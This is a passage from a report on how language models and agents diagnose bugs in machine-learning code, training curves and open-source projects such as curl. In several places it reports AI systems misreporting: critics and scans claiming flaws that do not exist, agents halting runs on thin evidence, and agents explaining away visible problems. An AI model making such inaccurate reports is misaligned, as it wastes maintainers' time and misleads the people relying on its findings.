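Cao and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt that named the task, the dataset and the goal, such as better accuracy. With this prompt, ChatGPT found 50 faults and repaired 43, and it found both faults in the misread classifier in all five attempts. When the researchers also told it where the remaining faults were, the number of repairs rose to 55 and then 58. In one program it still could not repair, it kept treating the task as one where examples could belong to several categories at once, apparently because the function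 that generated the data had "multilabel" in its name.

Newer models seem to need less of this help. *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on finding faults in beginners' programs and found that the wording of the prompt mattered little for OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 but a lot for GPT-4. But beginners' exercises usually have an obvious purpose, and no model can infer a program's purpose from the code if the code doesn't show it.

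### Common mistakes in machine-learning code

Some mistakes make a program's score look too good. The most important is data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into training, so the model does well on the test partly because it has already seen some of the answers. For example, a programmer might fill gaps in a table with each column's average before splitting the table into training and test sets, so that the averages include test data. Both steps are correct but in the wrong order, so a reader has to follow the data through the whole script to notice the fault.

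Kumar, Lones and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Pitfalls*, described 20 common mistakes of this and other kinds and prepared one program for each. Google's Gemini generated the programs, and a human expert checked them. In most cases Gemini made the mistake without being asked to. The researchers then asked GPT-4 (through GitHub Copilot) and the open models DeepSeek-Coder-V2, Code Llama and CodeQwen to list the problems.

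Average recall was 50% for Copilot and 30–37% for the others. All four did well on mistakes covered in an introductory course, such as judging a model by accuracy alone when one category is much more common (90% on average) or testing on the training data (80%). They caught some leaks fairly often, such as testing a combined model on data used to train its component models (69%), but they missed most of the leaks that arise while a script prepares its data. Average recall was 3% for filling in missing values before the split, 3% for choosing the most informative columns before the split, and 2% for a medical dataset in which recordings from the same patient ended up on both sides. For that program, replies often suggested deleting the `patient_id` column as uninformative, although it was the clue to the fault.

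Copilot found one of the simpler leaks, scaling the data before the split, every time. The open models usually missed it. For the gap-filling program, one reply listed as a fault that the script only "transformed" the test data instead of scaling it like the training data. The script was right on this point, because test data should be scaled with numbers learned from the training data. A student who followed the advice would have added a second leak to the one the model had missed.

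Kumar and colleagues did not count false alarms because they judged that an unnoticed mistake does more damage than a false warning. That is defensible for teaching, but a model that listed all 20 mistakes for every program would have scored 100%. The study also used only one program per mistake, and the models are now old, so the percentages matter less than the contrast between textbook errors and leaks in data preparation.

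*scicode-lint* (2026) looked for such mistakes with more recent models, in code that accompanied published scientific papers. Of 32 papers with a self-contained training script, 24 had at least one finding that a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, confirmed. A second model's agreement is weaker evidence than a rerun, but the high share suggests that these mistakes are common in published research. The tool raised substantially fewer false alarms when it read only complete scripts. A code fragment that scales its data without splitting it may look like a leak when the split is in another file.

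### Critics that invent bugs

Developers also use models as critics that read ordinary software code and report what is wrong with it. OpenAI's 2024 work on them found that critics that caught more of the real bugs also reported more bugs that did not exist, a trade-off that the F score does not show.

Some false alarms come from the request itself. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, compared critics that only had to accept or reject a program with critics that also had to explain and fix it. After Farrag corrected errors in the benchmark's labels, the critics that had to explain and fix rejected 5.9% of correct programs, compared with 3.7% for the others. Their explanations and fixes were very good when the program was actually faulty, and 93.1% of those fixes passed the tests, but some of the fixes they proposed for correct programs broke working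 code.

Even a low error rate on correct programs can make a large share of rejections false, because most code that developers submit is correct. Farrag works through an example of 100 submissions, ten of them buggy. The critic that explains and fixes would catch nearly all ten and supply 9.2 working fixes, but it would also reject about five of the 90 correct programs. Around a third of its rejections would then be false, even though it rejects only 5.9% of correct programs. The benchmarks of training programs above contain only faulty programs, so they cannot measure how often a model rejects correct ones.

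Adding more critics does not necessarily help. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in which more than 80 agents unanimously agreed that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a serious flaw, even though some of them had been instructed to attack the claim. The supposed flaw would have let an attacker decrypt messages by watching how the software reacts to malformed ones. A single test showed that it did not exist. The agents had all read the same code and probably misread it in the same way, so their agreement added little evidence.

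Results with current models are better. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) took 20 open-source projects as they stood on 1 January 2025 and collected the 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Ten recent models then searched the old versions for bugs. Agents that had to search a whole project at once found under 1% of the collected bugs. When the files were divided into small groups, each searched in a separate session, the best configuration, GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort, found 20.8%. No model's precision exceeded 8.1%.

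Most of the reported bugs were real, although more than nine in ten reports matched nothing on the maintainers' list, which is incomplete. Paina and colleagues had a panel of models check samples of the findings by trying to trigger each bug, and the panel confirmed 84% of those that weren't on the list. The researchers graded 180 findings themselves and agreed with 93% of the panel's verdicts, excluding inconclusive cases. The share confirmed was 64–73% for Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3, and 89–95% for the other models.

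The agents reported more local mistakes, such as a wrong comparison, while maintainers more often fixed code that failed to handle some kind of input. Paina and colleagues estimate that at the current pace more than two-thirds of the real bugs the agents found would go unfixed for at least ten years. A developer who asks why a program misbehaves still lacks a diagnosis if the reported bugs are real but unrelated to the problem.

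Noticing a fault remains harder for models than repairing one. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on real programming tasks in which the human developer's solution had introduced a bug that surfaced a median of 88 days later. On average, the models completed 60.7% of the tasks, but only 14.8% without the later bug. They succeeded in 91.2% when the researchers told them what the bug was. Widely used instructions for reviewing code did not make the models better at foreseeing bugs.

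### Reports of flaws that do not exist: the curl project

The curl project has dealt with invented bugs for longer than most. curl is a free program and library for transferring data over the internet, used in phones, cars and televisions. The project used to pay outsiders who reported security flaws. In 2025 and early 2026, it received a flood of reports written with chatbots. In the talk *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, described reports containing invented vulnerabilities, made-up function names, and alarms over `strcpy`, a C function that is dangerous when used carelessly but often harmless.

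Each report looked serious, so the team had to investigate it. Stenberg estimated that this took three or four people half an hour to three hours each, and the team received eight such reports in one week. Some of his colleagues had only about three hours a week for curl. By the end, fewer than 5% of reports described a real vulnerability, and the project closed its reward programme on 1 February 2026.

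In April 2026, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos*, "The slop situation is not a problem anymore." Almost every report still relied on AI, but the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to 15–16%, about where it had been before chatbots. The payments ended, the reporting platform changed and models improved at around the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told him they saw the same trend.

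A rate of 15–16% still means that most reports did not identify a vulnerability, although they had usually found a real problem. In his weekly email of 11 April 2026, Stenberg counted seven reports, one of which proved to be a vulnerability. The others tended to describe ordinary bugs or unclear documentation.

In May, the team received a scan of curl's code by Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had restricted to selected organisations because of its skill at finding security flaws. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg, in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, hours of checking confirmed only one, of low severity. Another was a bug but not a vulnerability. The other three described behaviour that curl's documentation already warned about, so the model had read the code correctly but misjudged what the code was supposed to do. The scan had included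 a second check of the source for every finding, but this did not catch the mistake. The scan also listed about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, with hardly any false alarms.

Stenberg doubted that Mythos was much better than its predecessors, but he considers AI tools far better at finding flaws than traditional analysers. Earlier AI scans had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in under a year.

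The project's main burden is now the number of reports that deserve attention. In a post quoted in *26th May 2026* (Willison, 2026), Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day, and that they were better than ever. The team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July to recover. In the autumn, Stenberg wrote on his blog (*All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, 2026) that curl had brought its next release forward to 14 October because of one report of a high-severity flaw, only the second or third such flaw since 2021. The release was also to fix 21 other vulnerabilities.

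## Reading training curves and telling overfitting from underfitting

Training curves plot the training loss and the validation loss as a run proceeds, so they show how the run went, which the code does not. People paste the loss values or a screenshot of the curves into a chatbot and ask why the model does badly on new data. A useful answer has to determine whether the model overfits or underfits, because the two conditions call for opposite changes.

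### The generalisation gap

The usual way to read the curves starts from the generalisation gap:

generalisation gap = validation loss − training loss

Valdenegro-Toro and Sabatelli (2022), in *Machine Learning Students Overfit to Overfitting*, define it this way and add that people generally say a model overfits when the gap is far above zero. Each training loss value comes from a small batch of examples, so the curve is noisy and it helps to smooth it first. *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio* (2026) averages the training loss over 14 steps, which covers about as much text as its validation measurement, and marks the step with the lowest validation loss.

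The two invented runs from the opening section, which both end with a validation loss of 0.60, show how the gap works. Suppose each run trains a neural network to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a customer will cancel a contract. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the right answer. A network that always answers "50%" has a loss of 0.69, and a perfect one has a loss of 0.

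| Epoch | Overfitting run: training | Validation | Gap | Underfitting run: training | Validation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

At the end of the overfitting run, the network typically gives the right answer a probability of about 95% on the training examples and 55% on new ones. In the underfitting run, the figures are 56% and 55%, so the network does little better than guessing.

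The validation loss is the training loss plus the gap. The gap makes up 0.55 of the final 0.60 in the overfitting run, and 0.02 of the final validation loss in the underfitting run. The standard remedies for overfitting shrink the gap but usually raise the training loss, so they can only help where there is a gap to shrink.

Stopping early, at epoch 10, gives the overfitting run a validation loss of 0.47 instead of 0.60, but it leaves the underfitting run at 0.64, which is worse than letting it finish.

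The other remedies all make the training data harder to fit. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step, weight decay pulls the network's weights towards zero, and a smaller network has less room to memorise. Suppose that together they raise the final training loss of the overfitting run from 0.05 to 0.20 and cut the gap to 0.25, so the validation loss falls to 0.45. In the underfitting run, suppose they raise the training loss from 0.58 to 0.64 and remove the gap, so the validation loss is also 0.64. Even if the training loss had not risen, removing the gap would have lowered the validation loss by only 0.02.

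The person who followed this advice may not notice the harm. The underfitting run's two curves now coincide, and someone told to close the gap will take that as success.

In real training, too, the same setting may need to change in opposite directions depending on whether the model risks overfitting or underfitting. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) trains a language model on a mix of predicting the next word and filling in hidden words. When the model saw the same data 128 times, it overfitted unless the mix contained more filling-in. When it saw the data only four times, overfitting was not a problem, and the mix needed more next-word prediction so that the model would learn faster.

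### Why underfitting is harder to see

A widening gap between the training and validation curves is easy to spot, but recognising underfitting requires knowing what loss the network should reach. DNN-Tuner, an automatic tuning tool described in *Automatic Setting of DNN Hyper-Parameters by Mixing Bayesian Optimization and Tuning Rules* (2020), diagnoses overfitting from a large gap. For underfitting it needs a threshold on the loss itself, and the right threshold depends on the problem.

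In the invented underfitting run, 0.58 may be the best possible result. If customers cancel for reasons missing from the data, no network can predict cancellations well, and a larger one would only overfit.

A bug can also produce these curves. Valdenegro-Toro and Sabatelli list too few epochs, an unsuitable model, the wrong loss formula, and an output range that does not match the labels as possible causes of high training and validation loss. Checking whether the network can memorise a handful of examples can rule out some of these causes, but the curves alone are not enough to tell them apart.

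The gap has no agreed threshold either. Valdenegro-Toro and Sabatelli consider it a judgment call whether a model is overfitting, and prefer to treat overfitting as a matter of degree. They advise paying particular attention to a gap that grows with the number of epochs. In the invented run, the strongest sign of overfitting is that the validation loss rises after epoch 10 while the training loss keeps falling.

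### Curves that mislead

Dropout can make the training loss higher than the validation loss, which can hide overfitting. Programs usually measure the training loss with dropout on and the validation loss with it off, so dropout tends to raise only the training loss. Suppose the training loss is 0.50 and the validation loss is 0.45. The model doesn't seem to be overfitting. But if the training loss were measured again with dropout off, it might be 0.30, which is 0.15 below the validation loss. Anyone who asks a chatbot about such a run should include the code, because the loss values alone do not show how the program measured them.

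A flat loss curve at the start may only reflect warm-up, when the learning rate climbs from near zero to its full value. The network barely changes during this phase, so its loss may hardly move. Someone who sees only the curve could wrongly conclude that the network has learned all it can.

Agents have stopped runs on similarly thin evidence. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) tested agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on analysing videos of fruit flies. One agent ended a training run after three epochs because it had "plateaued", then switched to a method that did worse at first and let that one continue. In four other cases, an agent stopped training because it mistook total processor time for elapsed time and so overestimated how long the script had run by a factor of 13 to 42.

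Leakage, where the test data repeats training examples, can also hide overfitting. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (2026) examined networks trained on 56 small artificial languages. The networks overfitted in all of them, but in some the test loss stayed close to the training loss. For one such language, nearly 96% of the million test samples were the strings "a" and "aa", both of which were in the training data. Another language had 13,717 different test strings, only six of which were also in the training set of ten samples. Languages with more overlap tended to have lower test loss (the correlation was −0.75 when the networks were trained on ten samples).

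The diagnosis can also depend on the measure used. Validation loss can rise while the share of correct answers stays the same. Suppose a network answers ten yes-or-no questions, assigning the right answer a probability of 70% on nine of them and 40% on the tenth. Its loss is 0.41. After more training, it assigns the right answer 95% on the nine and 0.1% on the tenth. Nine of the ten answers are still correct, but the loss has risen to 0.74 because the network is now far too confident in its one wrong answer.

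*StutterStigma-TR* (2026) reports that when a model was trained to detect prejudice about stuttering in Turkish texts, its validation loss began to rise after the first few epochs, but its macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the categories, did not fall with it. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) found that language models kept improving on multiple-choice tests after their validation loss had started to rise. These tests only require the model to rate the right option above the others, and the right option's margin kept widening. Performance on programming tests eventually declined, but later than expected from the validation loss.

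Whether these models overfit depends on their use. Valdenegro-Toro and Sabatelli advise judging overfitting only by the losses, while *StutterStigma-TR* uses macro-F1 to choose which version of the model to keep. A rising loss matters to someone who relies on the probabilities, for example to decide which customers to call first. If only the predicted category matters, stopping at the lowest validation loss may discard a better model.

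A poor measure can also hide underfitting. If 95% of customers stay, a network that predicts "stays" for everyone is about 95% accurate on both the training and validation data. The accuracy curves are high and flat with no gap between them, although the network has learned nothing about who leaves.

Some curves do not have the shape people expect from textbooks. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that a language model's scores dipped and then recovered during further training on 20,000 worked maths problems, so a person who stopped at the dip would have kept a worse model. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) plots error against the amount of training data instead of time. About 15% of its curves significantly broke the expected pattern, in which more data always helps and each addition helps less. The share was 1.5% for CatBoost, a method based on decision trees,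 and 28% for a simple neural network. Collecting more data is a standard remedy for overfitting, but it sometimes raises the error at first.

### Why a model might reach for overfitting

Valdenegro-Toro and Sabatelli collected mistakes from their machine learning students' homework and exams at the University of Groningen. They list 13 misconceptions about what overfitting is, and in ten of them students diagnose overfitting too readily. Students did so because the training loss had reached zero, had stopped falling, or was rising. A rising training loss is, if anything, a sign of a bug or a bad learning rate. Students also tended to overlook underfitting because the training and validation curves were close together.

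This evidence comes from teaching experience and includes no counts. The exam question described a validation loss much higher than the training loss, the classic sign of overfitting, and the teachers were looking specifically for misconceptions about overfitting, so they were unlikely to catch students who made the opposite mistake.

The human-written text that language models learn from may give overfitting more attention than underfitting. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) says that both limit accuracy on new data, but it covers them under the heading "Overfitting" and first mentions underfitting in brackets. *Machine learning for radiative hydrodynamics in astrophysics* (2026) recommends training for enough epochs to avoid underfitting and offers several strategies against overfitting. A model trained on many such texts might diagnose overfitting by default. This effect on models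 is a hypothesis, which the two texts only illustrate.

Related evidence supports it a little. *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026), in which language models tune other systems, attributes their proposals to a "learned prior" that speeds up the early search but draws them towards conventional settings. But in *ResearchGym* (2026), research agents with poor early results blamed the settings or too little training and did not question the approach itself. Blaming too little training is a diagnosis of underfitting. One agent predicted that results would improve as its long jobs continued, but the final performance was 50 times below the baseline.

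A language model that tends to diagnose overfitting would sometimes be right. If someone has trained a large network on a small dataset and reports only a poor validation loss, the network is probably overfitting. The guess becomes a hallucinated diagnosis when the language model states it as established, or sticks to it after seeing a training loss of 0.58. Even as a first guess, it can mislead. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, 20,000 examples might seem few for a model of that size, but signs of underfitting were more visible under the default settings. Clear overfitting appeared mainly when the researchers combined a high constant learning rate with 16 epochs.

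No published study seems to have measured how often current models confuse overfitting with underfitting. Researchers could test this by giving models pairs of runs like the two above, with the same final validation loss, along with some healthy runs. They could then compare the models' answers from the validation loss alone with their answers from both curves.

### The Tea Leaves benchmark

The closest measurement is about predicting how a training run will continue. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called Tea Leaves, built from 682 real training runs of language models. It has 150 runs each of pretraining (the first, largest stage of training), fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. The other 232 are runs that 184 people shared on Hugging Face, a site for publishing models.

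A model receives the first 20% of a curve as numbers, along with the run's settings, a description and parts of the code, and predicts the curve at eight later points. The researchers tested 11 language models and eight other forecasting methods.

Losses and rewards have different scales, so the researchers compared each forecast with a crude baseline that repeats the last observed value. They divided the forecast's error by the baseline's error, combined these ratios across runs with a geometric mean, and subtracted the result from 1 to get the skill score. A perfect forecast scores 1, repeating the last value scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

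The paper's example has two runs. In one, the forecast is off by 0.05 and the crude forecast by 0.20, a ratio of 0.25. In the other, the errors are 0.30 and 0.20, a ratio of 1.5. The geometric mean of the ratios is √(0.25 × 1.5) = 0.61, so the skill is 0.39. The total error falls by only 12.5%, from 0.40 to 0.35, so a skill of 0.39 does not mean that the forecast removed 39% of it. The geometric mean weights each run equally, so a run with large losses cannot dominate.

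| Forecaster | Loss curves (pretraining and fine-tuning) | Reinforcement learning | Shared runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| LC-PFN (curve fitting) | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Repeating the last value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The program LC-PFN extends a curve from its shape, without any information about the experiment. It nearly matches the best language models on smooth loss curves, so forecasting those well requires little understanding of training. Reward curves are noisy, and the two strongest models have a clear lead on them, while others do badly. Gemini 3.1 Pro was about as good as GPT-5.6 Sol on fine-tuning but scored −0.15 on reinforcement learning because it kept predicting that rewards would improve.

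Every method lost most of its skill on the shared runs, mainly because of sparse logging. These runs had about seven measurements, compared with 59 for the others. When the researchers removed measurements from the more fully logged curves and added similar noise, they reproduced 95% of the drop.

The description and code helped most when the start of the curve was misleading. They cut Claude Opus 5's error by about a third on pretraining runs where warm-up took up at least half of the visible curve, but increased its error on the other pretraining runs.

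A separate test measured more directly whether models can link a setting to its effect. Nine models each saw two complete curves from the same series of experiments and two sets of settings, and had to match each curve to its settings. Guessing gives 50%. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were right 82–86% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Luna 69%. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Next-80B were at chance.

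This task is closer to diagnosis, but much easier, because the model only has to choose between two answers. When the researchers gave four choices instead, no model scored above 34%, compared with 25% for guessing. Someone who asks why a training run went badly doesn't give the model a list of answers to choose from.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether any method could warn of a failure, such as a loss that jumps and does not recover. They matched 100 failed runs with 200 healthy ones. When the failure was 2% of the planned training away, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each rated the failing run as riskier than a healthy one about 73% of the time. When it was 10% away, the rates were 67% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 61% for Claude Opus 5.

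The language models were weak as a practical alarm. When the researchers allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the models caught 22–36% of the failures. A conventional classifier using statistics of the curve caught 41%, the best result apart from a simple threshold on one measurement. That threshold caught 51%, but the researchers had used the same measurement to label 38 of the failures. The language models cited the run's settings in 77% of their false alarms and 50% of their correct early alarms, so a setting that looks risky is apparently a poor reason to expect a failure.

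### Forecasting a curve and diagnosing it

Someone can forecast the loss correctly but misdiagnose its cause, or the reverse. For the invented underfitting run, "the loss will stay near 0.58" is a good forecast whether the network is too small, the loss formula is wrong or the customers are unpredictable, but each of those causes needs a different response. LC-PFN has a skill of 0.62 on loss curves and cannot name a cause.

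*An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) shows that a language model's training loss can suddenly shoot up because the learning rate is too high or because the data is too noisy. The study distinguished the two causes by tracking the largest of the scores that determine how heavily the model weights one word when processing another. Runs with a high learning rate were at risk of diverging once this score passed about 4,000. In runs with noisy data, the score stayed below that level even when every run diverged. A chatbot given only the loss will probably suggest a lower learning rate, but it can't determine whether that is the right fix.

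In *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs*, Jahan (2026) planted faults in 38 real training programs and collected 5,542 runs to measure how much the logged numbers reveal about the cause of a problem. A simple classifier, not a language model, used the first five epochs to identify which of four types of fault a run had. When it had trained on other runs of the same programs, its balanced accuracy was 0.469. On programs it had never seen, this fell to 0.279, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing, because it had largely learned to recognise the programs. A more powerful classifier, or a language model that also reads the code, might do better, but the result gives little reason to trust a cause inferred from the curves of an unfamiliar program.

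### Reading plots as images

Zhao and colleagues gave the models numbers. People often send a screenshot, and the model then also has to read the picture.

*QCalEval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on plots from another field, quantum computing. Quantum computers need constant calibration, and engineers judge each calibration experiment by looking at a plot. The benchmark has 243 cases from 22 kinds of experiment, and 18 models that can read images were tested on it. The models described the plots well, scoring 65–91 out of 100, but did much worse at classifying the outcome (32–67) and diagnosing the calibration (37–75).

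The models tended to mistake poor settings for expected behaviour, which they did in 60.7% of the cases where poor settings were the right answer. They detected the features of the plot but did not interpret them as signs of a problem. Cases were easiest when the failure was visually obvious and hardest when a failed experiment looked like a successful one.

Training curves are more common in a model's training text than quantum calibration plots, so these rates may not carry over. But models could well make similar errors, because an underfitting run with two smooth, close curves also looks like a success. If models treat such plots as they treated the calibration plots, they will mistake the run for a normal one rather than an overfitted one.

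Agents that inspect their own plots have shown the same weakness. In the fruit-fly study, researchers sorted the times an agent looked at an image of its results. Sometimes the agent found a real problem and fixed it. In other cases, the image did not answer the agent's question, or the agent misread a visible problem or noticed it but explained it away as harmless. These failures outnumbered the improvements in every task where agents looked at images.

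Labelled examples helped the stronger models with the calibration plots. When they were first shown one expert-labelled plot of each possible outcome from the same kind of experiment, Claude Opus 4.6's diagnosis score rose from 60.5 to 89.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 71.2 to 89.8. Several smaller open models got worse, including Qwen3.5-9B, which lost 18.4 points. Zhao and colleagues saw a comparable benefit from adding the complete curves of three related past runs to the prompt, which cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error in forecasting loss curves by 39%. Giving the models tools to run code and search the literature helped much less.

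## Runs that look healthy but train the wrong thing

A falling loss shows only that the model is fitting the targets the program supplies, so the curves can look as good with wrong targets as in a correct run. *Trains but Doesn't Learn* (Ding and Zhan, 2026) cites an older result that neural networks can reach a loss near zero on randomly assigned labels, where there is nothing to learn.

Validation loss would expose random labels, because the model could not predict them on new examples. It is little help in catching a systematic mistake, because the same program usually prepares both the training and validation data, so the mistake appears in both.

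### A wrong loss mask, step by step

Suppose a company fine-tunes a chat model on past conversations so that it can answer customers. The training program uses a chat template to turn each conversation into one sequence of tokens, with markers showing where each speaker's turn begins and ends. A loss mask selects the tokens that count towards the loss. The model should learn to write replies, not customers' messages, so the mask should select only the reply and the marker that ends it.

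The programmer leaves the mask at a setting that counts every token, which Ding and Zhan describe as the default in mainstream fine-tuning software. A typical conversation has 40 tokens in the customer's messages and 10 in the reply. The invented figures below compare this run with a correct one.

| Average loss | Wrong mask: start | Wrong mask: end | Right mask: start | Right mask: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
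| Customer's 40 tokens | 2.00 | 1.00 | not counted | not counted |
| Reply's 10 tokens | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| Loss in the log | 1.90 | 1.08 | 1.50 | 0.60 |

The loss falls steadily in both logs. With the wrong mask, about 98% of the fall comes from the model getting better at predicting what customers write, and the replies barely improve. The program raises no error, because the tokens are valid, the tensors have the right shapes and the loss is an ordinary number. The program applies the same mask to the validation conversations, so the validation loss falls too.

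When the company tries the chatbot, the replies are still poor. Someone gives a language model the two curves, which show training and validation losses close together at about 1.08. That looks like underfitting, so the model might suggest training for longer, which would make the chatbot even better at imitating customers.

A mask can also select too little. In tests that Wen and colleagues describe, Amazon's Plumbline system found that the mask for GLM-5.3-Flash left out the token that ends a reply, so the run never trained the model to stop. The loss still fell as usual because the rest of each reply counted toward it.

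The chat template can do similar damage. Tran and Dang (2026), in *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, once with PyTorch and once with an independent framework, on 168,574 questions and answers, mostly from medical exams. Qwen3's template opens the final reply with an empty block for reasoning, which is easy to leave out. A mismatch in how the two programs formatted the text changed the loss on held-out examples by 0.15, about 500 times as much as the arithmetic faults they found. The held-out loss fell by only 0.37 between the first and last evaluations of a full run. Without the second program, this error would have gone unnoticed.

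But a wrong mask does not always matter. When Ding and Zhan trained four models to sort bank customers' questions by topic, counting every token in the loss lowered accuracy by at most four percentage points, and sometimes not at all. A wrong mask found in the code is a real fault, but it may not be the cause of a poor score.

### Runs that train but do not learn

Ding and Zhan studied agents that fine-tune models for paying customers, who care about the finished model, not the loss. They define a run that "trains but does not learn" as one that passes the first of two checks and fails the second.

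A run passes the training check if it starts, completes a set number of steps, and keeps its loss finite and its gradients bounded. Gradients are the numbers that determine how training adjusts each of the model's internal values. To pass the learning check, the fine-tuned model must beat the original on held-out examples by at least a margin fixed in advance, between 6 and 8 percentage points depending on the task, and the improvement must be statistically significant at the 5% level.

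This definition describes a symptom, whatever its cause. In an early round with cheaper agents, all four runs that met it came from one task, where the original model already had little room to improve. A baseline program that made no decisions of its own also failed on that task, so the agents' choices were not the cause.

Ding and Zhan corrupted the training data or the mask for the bank questions to find out which faults their checks would catch. They swapped the topic labels with one another, added noise to the labels, or counted every token in the loss. They trained each of four models three times per condition, and the table gives the accuracy on held-out questions.

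| Model | Before fine-tuning | Correct training | Swapped labels | Noisy labels | Wrong mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.328 | 0.784 | 0.038 | 0.335 | 0.767 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.329 | 0.791 | 0.040 | 0.335 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.307 | 0.797 | 0.045 | 0.386 | 0.773 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.239 | 0.755 | 0.033 | 0.216 | 0.717 |

All 12 runs with swapped labels and 11 of the 12 with noisy labels trained without learning. None of the runs with the wrong mask had this problem, probably because the answers in this task are very short labels.

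The researchers also built a detector that works during training. Every ten steps, it measures the loss on 64 correctly labelled examples and subtracts the training loss. It raises an alarm if this gap grows more than chance would explain, using a statistical test that limits false alarms to 5% of correct runs. It raised no alarms in 36 correct runs, and it caught 11 of the 12 runs with swapped labels but none of the 11 failed runs with noisy labels. Swapped labels were probably easier to detect because they teach the model wrong answers, which raises the loss on the correctly labelled examples. Noisy labels mostly left the model performing as it did before training.

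Even the successful alarms came late, at a median of step 250 out of 300. The detector also needs 64 correctly labeled examples. If the person who set up the run misunderstood the task, those labels would be wrong in the same way.

An agent can cause this kind of failure by misreading a request. Ding and Zhan built a version of the task in which the mask determined the outcome. Accuracy rose by 0.45 with the right mask and fell by 0.49 without it, and both runs finished normally. The agents specified the right mask when the request was clear. When it was deliberately ambiguous, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini left the masking out in all five attempts, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in two of five. Human engineers working with a coding assistant made the mistake in one of five.

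Newer agents did better. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro completed 38 full deliveries on four tasks, one with an ambiguous request, and every model they delivered passed the learning check. Zero failures in 38 attempts is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8%. In a separate check, the wrong mask was harmless at every training length tested, so an agent could have made that mistake and still passed.

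Twelve runs trained without learning, all on a task that the researchers had excluded because even the correct settings improved the model by at most 1.5 percentage points. In one episode, the agent retrained the model 15 times. The usual signals were normal each time, and the model ended no better than the original. The task is a poor measure of the agents' skill, but it shows that these signals can look normal even when training repeatedly fails.

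### Comparing a run with a trusted reference

A held-out score can show that a run went wrong, but seldom where. Plumbline locates the fault by comparing each part of a run with something known to be right, such as the model's official files or an independent calculation. Wen and colleagues ran it on newly released models in September and October 2026 and found the 61 problems mentioned in the opening section, 32 of them silent.

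Comparisons of individual parts were the first to find 29 of those 32. Plumbline also runs whole training jobs and checks that they follow their recipe and remain stable to the end. These runs were the first to find 21 of the 61 problems, but only one of the 21 was silent. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that passed the whole-run checks.

The main test of the model's layers compares gradients. Plumbline runs one training step in the framework and the same step in the model's own published code, which runs on an ordinary processor at high precision. For each group of layers it computes

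s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

where g is the framework's gradient, g_ref is the reference gradient, and the bars stand for the overall size of a list of numbers. If the two gradients are identical, s is 0. If the framework's gradient is eight times too large, s is 7. Wen and colleagues found exactly this error in some weights of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When the framework split the work across eight processors, it added up the same partial results twice.

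Correct runs also differ slightly because of rounding, so Plumbline needs a tolerance. It measures how much two runs of the same recipe differ and how much the reference changes when run at lower precision. A group of layers fails if s exceeds four times the larger of these two differences.

In Wen and colleagues' results from three models, layers with no known defect were at most 3.44 times the noise, and the defective layers that failed were at least 4.35 times the noise. The limit separates the two groups only narrowly, and a small fault could fall below it.

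The system divides the work to limit the damage from a wrong guess about the cause. A coding agent reads the documentation, chooses which checks and settings to run, forms hypotheses and proposes fixes. It cannot change what counts as a pass, because each version of Plumbline has fixed rules. An incomplete comparison never passes. A human reviewer sets the task, approves the agent's plan and decides on critical changes, such as a fix that would alter what a check tests. A second agent then reconstructs each finding from the raw records, and the reviewer confirms it.

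The agent can still propose a hallucinated diagnosis, but it can't decide whether that diagnosis passes. Fifty of the 61 diagnoses identified the responsible code. Wen and colleagues don't report how many faults Plumbline missed, which would require knowing the total number of faults.

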